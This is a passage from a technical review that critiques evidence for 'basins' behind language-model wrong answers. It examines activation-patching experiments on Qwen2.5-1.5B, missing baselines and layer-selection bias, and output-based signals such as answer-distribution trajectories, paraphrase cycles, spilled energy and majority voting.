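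### Right and wrong answers to the same prompt

Comparing answers to different questions mixes the effect of being wrong with the effect of the question. Akarlar avoided this by sampling 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, at a temperature of 0.7. A program classified each completion as right, wrong or other by searching it for listed words. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two wrong.

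These 27 include 12 of the 14 prompts with a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". (A summary table gives 13, but the full list of results has 12.) They also include 8 of the 22 prompts about invented people, places and theories. A right answer to a prompt about something invented has to express doubt, and almost any fluent continuation is wrong.

In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the predictions of the right and wrong runs clearly differed as soon as the model had written one token. Akarlar describes this as an early commitment to a trajectory. But a model without basins would show the same split, because the sampler chose the first token. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point with a guessing game. If a model agrees to choose a secret number and later says "7", the answer does not show that it had chosen 7 before it was asked.

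Larger models also sometimes choose between competing answers at the first token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave about half its probability to three tokens that could begin a version of that name, "Saint" (0.24), "St" (0.12) and "C" (0.13). But the most likely single token was "Mos" (0.31), so the model began a wrong answer. Explaining this error doesn't require a basin, because it results from choosing the most likely token instead of adding up the probabilities of tokens that begin the same answer.

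In the nine instruction-tuned models, which had 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers. This share rose with model size. However, about 80% of these errors began with a token that could also begin the right answer, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". In those cases, the probability may have been for the wrong answer. Clear cases like the cathedral made up 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

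### Patching the capital of Myanmar

Akarlar used activation patching to test whether hidden states cause the answer. For one prompt, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model wrote the right answer, Naypyidaw, in 3 of 20 completions and a wrong one in the other 17, usually Yangon in the published example.

Suppose that "Nay" and "Yang" are the first tokens of the two answers. A correction experiment would then work as follows:

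1. Run the model on the prompt followed by "Nay", and save the hidden vector at the last token after layer 20.
2. Run it on the prompt followed by "Yang".
3. Replace the vector at the last token after layer 20 with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, sample the next token, and continue without further changes.

If the completed text names Naypyidaw, the patch has corrected the answer. A corruption experiment swaps the roles of the two runs. Akarlar ran three trials on each of eight prompts, for a total of 24 trials in each direction at each layer.

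The peak rates given earlier, 87.5% for corruption and 33.3% for correction, come from layers 20 and 24. The averages across all layers are about 68% and 16%. Akarlar concludes that the basin of a wrong answer is easy to enter and hard to leave.

However, the patch leaves "Yang" in the text. Layers below the patched one have already computed keys and values for that token, and every later token can attend to them. Once the model has written "Yang", it can hardly name Naypyidaw without contradicting itself. This effect should also make right answers harder to corrupt, so this effect alone cannot explain the asymmetry. But it explains why a patch after the first token might fail to correct an answer.

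It also offers another explanation for an earlier result. Akarlar removed a direction associated with hallucination from the hidden states, and the signal returned within two or three steps. A basin could have restored it, but so could the prompt and the text already written, which the intervention did not change.

### The missing baseline for corruption

Judging a patch requires knowing how often the answer would have been right or wrong without it. For corrections, Akarlar resampled the prompts without a patch and got right answers in 10.4% of 48 runs. Patching in a state from a right answer to a different prompt gave 12.5%, as did patching in a state from another wrong answer to the same prompt. The paper has no matching controls for corruption. It compares the corruption rate with the same 10.4% rate of right answers, but should compare it with the unpatched rate of wrong answers.

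In the full list of results, 55% of the unpatched completions across all 27 prompts were wrong, 32% were right and the rest were unclassifiable. Only 10.4% of the resampled answers to the eight patched prompts were right, so these prompts must have been harder than average, and their error rate without patching was probably above 55%.

Another experiment happens to include a better control. Akarlar applied the patch at different steps, starting with step 0, before the model had written anything. The right and wrong runs have identical hidden states at that point, so the patch changes nothing. The reported corruption rates for all steps range from 58% to 67%, so even this patch "corrupted" at least 58% of right runs. The step-0 rate must be the rate at which the model gives wrong answers to these prompts without a patch.

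Compared with these baselines, the average patch raised the rate of right answers by about 6 percentage points and the rate of wrong answers by at most about 10. This gap is much smaller than the one between 16% and 68%, and with so few trials it may be due to chance. A fair test would also patch right runs with states from other right runs of the same prompt.

### How stable the patching results are

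The paper reports the patch at layer 20 and step 1 three times, as part of three different experiments, with different results.

| Experiment | Wrong runs corrected | Right runs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the layer | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Varying the step | 29.2% | 58% to 67% |
| Varying the number of patched steps | 12.5% | 58.3% |

Variation of this size is normal with 24 trials, since each trial changes the rate by about 4 percentage points. But the paper's headline figure of 87.5% did not recur when the test was repeated.

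Choosing the best of 28 layers also inflates the result. If every layer had the same true corruption rate of 68%, and all trials were independent, the best layer would reach 87.5% or more in over half of such experiments. Likewise, if the true correction rate were 16% at every layer, the best layer would reach 33.3% or more in over half of them. The results for neighbouring layers support this explanation, because corruption was 75% at layer 19, 87.5% at layer 20 and 62.5% at layer 21, although a single layer usually changes the residual stream only slightly.

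Akarlar reports a significant difference between the best correction rate and the unpatched baseline (p = 0.025), but the test does not account for picking the best of 28 layers. The table of controls attributes the 33.3% result to layer 20, but it comes from layer 24.

The evidence that correction needs sustained intervention is weak for similar reasons. The correction rate at layer 20 rose from 12.5% (3 of 24 trials) when one step was patched to 33.3% (8 of 24) when four were, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. A single patch at layer 24 also reached 33.3%, so the four-step patch did no better than the best single one.

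Akarlar acknowledges many of these limits, including the single small model, the few trials, the lack of correction for multiple comparisons, and the crude classification of answers. The paper also says that its method measures the consequences of the first different token, not the cause of the fork. It calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition, with the layers chosen in advance.

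### Predicting errors from the prompt

Akarlar also asked whether the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any tokens, determines how likely an error is. A linear probe at layer 15 predicted each prompt's error rate with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was already 0.62 at the first layer, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the wording of the prompts.

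Within each category of prompt, most of this predictive power disappears. The correlation was −0.05 for prompts about invented things and −0.20 for prompts with false premises. It was 0.45 for factual prompts, but there were only 14 of them, so this could be chance. The probe therefore mainly detects the category of a prompt, and some categories produce more errors than others.

Clustering the same states produced five groups, which Akarlar interprets as different regimes, each with its own dominant basin. One group consists of 13 false-premise prompts. Another, called the retrieval cluster, consists of six factual prompts with an average error rate of 7%. Its size and error rate match those of the six prompts about US presidents. The model answered those prompts correctly in only 2 of 120 completions, and most of the other completions were unclassifiable. A low rate of recognised errors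 is therefore not evidence that the model retrieved the facts.

### Tests on larger models

The closest larger tests use different tasks, but several include the controls that the corruption experiment lacked. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a model that had to flag hazards. One form of steering corrected a minority of the missed hazards and disrupted a majority of the correct detections, and random perturbations did the same. A patch can therefore corrupt right answers more often than it corrects wrong ones because of damage unrelated to its content. Another steering method, used at high strength, corrected 19 missed hazards and disrupted only 4 correct detections.

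Patching in hidden states from right answers can also reduce accuracy. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that predicted whether a 3-billion-parameter model's written reasoning would reach the right answer, with an AUROC of 0.95. They then selected problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and patched hidden states from successful runs into new runs. This lowered accuracy from 65% to 35%, and using an equal blend of the successful run's state and the new run's state lowered it to zero.

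They conclude that the error signal is diagnostic, not causal. Subtracting the error direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which does not fit this conclusion neatly. But all the rates for that model are multiples of one fifteenth, so the gain is probably two problems out of 15.

Whether a single patch can correct an answer may depend on when it is applied. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, gave models 300 questions, each followed by either a right or a wrong one-token answer. In the two models where patching worked as intended, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, patching did not consistently restore the right answer at any group of layers once the wrong token was in place. Marín notes that the hidden state in the wrong run may simply reflect the wrong token the model was given.

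Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took hidden states from runs in which a model reasoned step by step about a GSM8K problem. They then patched one of these states into the end of a prompt that asked for only the final answer, before the model began to answer. Llama 3.1 8B normally got 8.7% of these direct answers right. After a single patch, it got between 18% and 33% right, depending on the layer.

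So correcting an answer does not always need sustained intervention. The patch may have worked by switching the model back to step-by-step reasoning, since many of the corrected outputs contained written steps. Random vectors of the same length reproduced only about a fifth of the successful patches, so the effect was not just due to random disturbance.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ran the largest test in both directions, reported in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied solutions to mathematics problems in which a model had written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, or the reverse. The study covers 3,253 right and wrong solutions by five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fixed their main predictions before scoring the held-out cases.

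This design avoids two problems with the Myanmar example. A sign has only two values, so the wrong answers do not outnumber the right ones. The intervention also happens just before the model writes the sign, so the wrong token is not yet in the text.

Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a direction associated with writing a minus sign from the residual stream. In Llama 3.3 70B, this changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs to plus signs in one of the two tasks, while random directions had no comparable effect. The subtraction left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged but made correct minus signs wrong. The direction therefore encodes the sign itself, and whether moving along it corrects an answer depends on which sign is right, so the result does not suggest that errors have a separate basin.

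The success rate varied from 4% to 93% across combinations of model and task. In Mistral, the same intervention made correct answers of every kind wrong. In Phi-4 it changed almost nothing, even though the layers that wrote the sign were as easy to locate as in the other models. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contributed to the same sign, giving that sign a median lead of 17.8 logits. A lead that large makes an answer very hard to change, whether or not the hidden state would return after being perturbed.

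These differences make it risky to generalise from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Effects can also depend on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched the last word of a line of verse to test whether this would change the model's rhyme in the next line. The effect was close to zero in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but 0.48 at 4 billion and 0.74 at 32 billion.

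## Evidence from outputs alone: repeated sampling, feedback loops and energy scores

Researchers can also study wrong answers without using a model's hidden states, by sampling many answers to one question, feeding the model's text back to it, or computing an energy from its output scores. Repeated sampling shows how often a wrong answer occurs, but few of these tests also disturb the model and check whether it returns to that answer.

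### How the leading answer changes during reasoning

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimated how likely a model was to reach each final answer as it wrote out its reasoning. They sampled one chain of reasoning per question, cut it off after every 16 tokens, and had the model finish it 16 times from each cut. The share of continuations ending in a given answer estimates that answer's probability at that point. A chain of 240 tokens has 16 points, including one before the first token, so it needs 256 continuations. The study covered 16 models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, three sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions.

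Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sorted the chains by when the right answer was dominant, meaning that no other answer had a larger share.

| Pattern | When the right answer is dominant | Answer the chain gave |
|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Throughout | Right |
| Rescue | At the end but not at the start | Right |
| Detour success | At the start and the end, with a gap between | Right |
| Fragile success | Not at the end | Right |
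| Never discovered | Never | Wrong |
| Escape | At the start but not at the end | Wrong |
| Failed rescue | Only partway through | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | At the end | Wrong |

"Escape" here means leaving the right answer, not a wrong one. Models with similar accuracy could have very different mixes of these patterns. The paper charts the mixes by model but gives no overall rates, so it does not establish how often a dominant wrong answer stays dominant. The "never discovered" pattern is the closest match to this case, but it also includes chains in which different wrong answers were dominant at different times.

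Sixteen samples also give only a rough estimate of the answers' probabilities. If two answers have true probabilities of 60% and 40% throughout a chain, the less likely one will lead in about 14% of the estimates and tie in another 14%. The study counts every change in the set of leading answers as a switch, so it would record a switch at about 45% of the steps even though the true probabilities stayed the same.

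Even with perfect estimates, the shares would settle on an answer in any model. Suppose 70% of the continuations from some point end in the answer 12. The original chain is one more continuation sampled with the same settings, so the share of 12 at the next point, averaged over everything the model might write in between, is also 70%, apart from effects of the length limit. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity with no average tendency to rise or fall. It still usually ends near 0 or 100%, because finished reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer. A program that outputs yes or no according to the majority of 15 coin flips would show the same early uncertainty, changes in the leading answer and eventual settling, although it has no attractors.

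The same reasoning limits how often a chain can leave a dominant wrong answer. If that answer has a 90% share, all the others together have 10%. A nonnegative martingale that starts at 10% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. So a dominant wrong answer will usually stay dominant even without a barrier around it. Evidence for a basin would have to come from a disturbance from outside the model, such as a corrected step that an experimenter writes into the chain.

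Other studies follow only the entropy of the answers. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right in 68.8% of the GSM8K chains whose entropy fell at every step and in 46.8% of the rest. On 500 competition problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. A steady fall is a useful sign, but nearly a third of the GSM8K chains with steadily falling entropy still ended in a wrong answer. Entropy cannot identify these chains, because a distribution with 90% on the right answer and 10% on a wrong one has the same entropy as one with those percentages swapped.

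Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that the most accurate combinations of model and task committed to an answer earlier than average, so early commitment is not a sign of error either. They counted a chain as committed once one answer's share reached 80% and stayed at or above that level to the end. Instruction-tuned models committed earlier than their base versions. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 delayed commitment but affected accuracy differently in different models.

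### Nearby runs that separate

If reasoning falls into basins, two runs that start almost identically should usually end in the same place. Jaca and colleagues reported signs of chaos that seem to contradict this. With random sampling turned off, they added tiny random vectors to the prompt's embeddings in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first produced identical text, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly moved apart.

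In chaotic systems, nearby trajectories typically separate smoothly and exponentially at first, but exponential curves fitted these runs poorly. One would expect a jump when two tokens have almost equal scores and a tiny change reverses their order, after which the runs continue from different texts.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. With a very short window, the runs separated almost at once. With an intermediate window, they never separated, because identical new text filled the window before any token differed, and the model could no longer attend to the altered prompt. With a window long enough to keep including the prompt, the runs separated after a delay.

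These results are consistent with convergence on an answer. The study compared the paths of the runs, not their final answers, and two runs can reach the same number in different words. The distances stayed bounded, but this does not imply an attractor, because the main measure was cosine distance, which cannot exceed 2 in any system.

The results within a single pass are more informative about hidden states. A small disturbance to one token grew in the first layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. An attractor in the middle layers would have made the disturbance shrink there, but its size remained proportional to its original size. The late shrinkage could reflect convergence, but Jaca and colleagues suggest that the network is narrowing its choice of next token, which requires no attractor.

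### Paraphrases that repeat every two rounds

An experimenter can feed a model its own output for as many rounds as they like. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the results, and so on for 15 rounds. The models soon stopped producing new wordings, and each version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" that prevents a majority from dominating and a "protection" that stops the majority from overpowering the minority.

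Wang and colleagues score this pattern as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds before, scaled so that identical texts score 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that returned the same sentence every time would also score 1, so the score alone does not distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. Comparing all the rounds with one another gives better evidence of a cycle, because the odd and even rounds formed two separate groups.

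The cycle persisted when the researchers chose at random among four differently worded instructions or alternated among four models. Repeated polishing, clarification and changes of style produced similar patterns. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the tasks being reversible, since the original sentence is also a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. Over successive rounds, each version also became easier to predict from the one before or the one after.

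If the state is the text, these results are reasonable evidence of an attracting cycle. But the cycle need not reflect an attractor in the hidden state, because each round starts a new pass and only the text carries over. A short program that replaces "safeguard" with "protection" and vice versa also repeats every two rounds, and it has no hidden state. The experiment with alternating models makes a hidden attractor an even less likely explanation, because different models have separate hidden spaces and their vectors cannot form a single trajectory. A shared preference for certain common wordings would explain the result.

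### Pushing a text loop somewhere else

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to redirect such a loop, and whether the change lasts. In most experiments, GPT-4o-mini generated text for 30 steps. Append mode adds each output to a growing transcript, replace mode substitutes each output for the previous text, and a third mode builds a dialogue between two roles. Kaplanski inserted text partway through, converted the recent transcript into a vector at each step, and clustered these vectors.

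In append mode, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. When Kaplanski inserted text written to fit the conversation but steer it elsewhere, about 40 tokens were enough to make a disturbed run and its undisturbed counterpart end in different clusters half the time. This rate levelled off near 67% as insertions got longer, so the insertion added at most about 32 percentage points. Neutral text had little or no effect.

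Kaplanski also counted runs that left their cluster when the text was inserted and were still outside it at the last step, because a different final cluster alone does not show that the insertion had a lasting effect. A stricter count included only those runs that ended in the same new cluster they were in just after the insertion. The table gives both counts for append mode.

| What the model could still read | Inserted tokens | Still outside the old cluster | Still in the new cluster |
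|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | 36% | about 16% |
| Whole transcript | 1,500 | 75–80% | 51% |
| Whole transcript | 2,000 | 75–80% | 32% |
| Whole transcript | 3,000 | 75–80% | 41% |

With the whole transcript, the share of runs outside the old cluster first passed 50% at about 400 tokens. The dip at 2,000 tokens in the last column is probably not a feature of the basins. When Kaplanski continued the runs for 50 more steps, the three figures became 53%, 46% and 46%.

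Memory clearly matters, but the comparison does not establish that the loop crossed a basin boundary. With the shorter memory, the inserted text disappeared from the transcript within 10 to 15 steps, and most runs did not stay in the cluster it had sent them to. With the whole transcript, the model could still read the inserted text at every step, so the lasting effect may come from that text rather than from crossing a boundary. Deleting only the inserted text after a few steps would separate the two explanations.

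In replace mode, the standard procedure made the inserted text itself the next state, so almost every run switched clusters automatically. This made replace mode look extremely fragile at first. When the model could read the inserted text but its own output became the next state, only 12% to 32% of runs switched.

Kaplanski warns that these clusters do not prove that the model has attractors inside it. The clusters also group texts by similarity rather than truth, so a loop's outputs could stay in one cluster while their claims changed from right to wrong.

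### Every classifier has an energy

An energy can be computed from the outputs of any model whose logits are available. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) defines the energy of an input paired with a label as the negative of that label's logit, and the energy of the input alone as the negative log-sum-exp of all the logits. This works for every softmax classifier, without retraining, because softmax has the form of the Boltzmann distribution.

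The relabelling is always possible, so it is not evidence of how a model computes its answer. The energy of the input also has an arbitrary zero point. Logits of 102 and 100 give two candidate tokens the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, but the input's energy is about −102.1 instead of −2.1. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not fix the overall level of the logits. In an Energy-Based Transformer, by contrast, training shapes the energy that the model descends.

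### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, use the level of the logits to detect errors. Their starting point is that one can compute the energy of a text such as "The capital of Italy is Rome" in two ways. One uses the logit of "Rome" when the model chose it. The other uses the log-sum-exp of all the logits at the next step, for whatever follows "Rome". If the logits described the energies of whole texts consistently, the two results would agree. Spilled energy is the difference between them:

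ΔE = (logit of the chosen token) − log Σₖ exp(logit of token k at the next step).

The paper's definition also gives this difference the opposite sign, so the example below follows the written-out formula. Suppose "Rome" has a logit of 5 and "Sydney" a logit of 1, and after either word the model's three candidates for the next token have logits 4, 3 and 1. The log-sum-exp of these three logits is about 4.35.

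| Answer | ΔE | ΔE after adding 10 to every next-step logit |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 5 − 4.35 = 0.65 | −9.35 |
| Sydney | 1 − 4.35 = −3.35 | −13.35 |

The wrong answer has the larger mismatch in the middle column, but adding 10 to every next-step logit changes both values of ΔE without changing any of the probabilities.

Setting each logit to the log-probability of the whole text up to and including that token would remove the mismatch completely. The two energies would then agree everywhere, because the probabilities of all one-token continuations of a text add up to the probability of the text. The model would make the same predictions, and therefore the same mistakes, with zero spilled energy. A nonzero value is therefore not a sign that the model's probabilities contradict one another. The measure can still be useful if the level of the logits varies with errors in trained models.

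It does on several tasks. Minut and colleagues first tested sums of 13-digit numbers, where spilled energy separated right from wrong results better than the logit did, even when the result was off by at most 10. However, they created the wrong results by adding random numbers to the right ones, so these were not the models' own errors. They then tested it on answers to nine benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC, where marginal energy is the log-sum-exp term alone.

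| Model | Logit | Trained probe | Marginal energy | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.569 | 0.628 | 0.577 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.546 | 0.642 | 0.629 | 0.732 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.495 | 0.621 | 0.772 | 0.739 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.634 | 0.656 | 0.711 | 0.775 |

Spilled energy did best in three of the four models and needs no training. How it compares with probes depends on whether the probes will be used on the task they were trained on. The probe scores average over classifiers trained on each of the nine benchmarks, so most of the averaged results come from testing a classifier on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, probes trained and tested on the same benchmark averaged about 0.86.

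Results also varied widely between benchmarks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, spilled energy in the same model scored 0.93 on one set of questions that require several facts, 0.55 on a test of resolving pronouns and 0.48 on judging film reviews. The score works best on the tokens that contain the answer. For open-ended questions, Minut and colleagues used a second language model to find these tokens. Restricting the score to them improved the average by about 24%. Without this restriction, punctuation and the first words of sentences caused false alarms, because many different tokens can plausibly follow them.

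Logit-based scores might help most when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, because the entropy of the samples is then zero, as it would be if they all gave the right answer. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) group sampled answers by meaning and compute energies from their logits. They report that this detects errors better than entropy does. But like spilled energy, this score only rates text the model has already written, and does not measure whether the model would return to the answer after a disturbance.

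### Wide basins and majority votes

Awadhiya uses an energy to choose among several sampled chains of reasoning. The method is based on the proposal that right answers have wide basins and hallucinations have sharp minima. A chain's energy E is its spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal is spread over its components, and each chain gets a weight proportional to exp(−βE). With β = 1, a chain with energy 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with energy 2, so two chains with energy 1 outweigh five with energy 2. The method raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on GSM8K from 84.7% to 90.1%.

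The gain may come from majority voting, not from the energy scores. When β = 0, every chain has the same weight, so adding up the weights for each answer gives a majority vote. The paper's abstract compares the method with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but not with majority voting. Voting alone often raises accuracy, as it did with relabelled puzzles in HRM.

The method also does not measure a basin's width, which would require changing a chain slightly and checking how much its energy rises, or whether the model still reaches the same answer. In three models, *HalluField* (2025) found larger changes in energy and entropy for hallucinated responses than for others, which loosely fits the idea of sharp minima. But ordinary uncertainty about the answer could produce the same difference, and how well the measures separated the two groups depended on the sampling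 temperature.

Some wrong answers have the widest basin, if width means the share of samples that reach an answer. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) sampled 24 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Qwen3-4B and defined a basin as all the solutions with the same final answer. The most common answer was right for 94.54% of the problems. For another 2.73%, the right answer was the second most common. Cai and colleagues describe a majority vote as choosing the most stable basin, but the vote measures only how often each answer appears.

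Their method for correcting such votes tests something closer to stability, because it asks the same model the question again in different ways. In one set of trials, the model first states its interpretation of the question. In another, it receives one interpretation as a hypothesis and works out the answer again. The method adds this evidence to the original vote and switches to the runner-up only if the combined evidence favours that answer.

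In one example, 18 of the original samples gave a wrong answer and 4 gave the runner-up. The runner-up led 13 to 8 when the model first stated what the question was asking, and 4 to 0 when it received an interpretation. A modest change to the prompt was enough for the wrong answer to lose its lead.

Other wrong majorities may be harder to shift. On a test of high-school mathematics, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by about four percentage points, only about 22% of the maximum possible gain from choosing better among the sampled answers. The remaining wrong answers were not necessarily stable, because the original votes count towards the total and can outweigh changed answers in the new trials.

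Therefore, none of these output-based tests demonstrates a wrong answer that is both frequent and stable under disturbance. The best candidates would be wrong answers that remained the most frequent answer to a question under every one of ARBITER's prompts.
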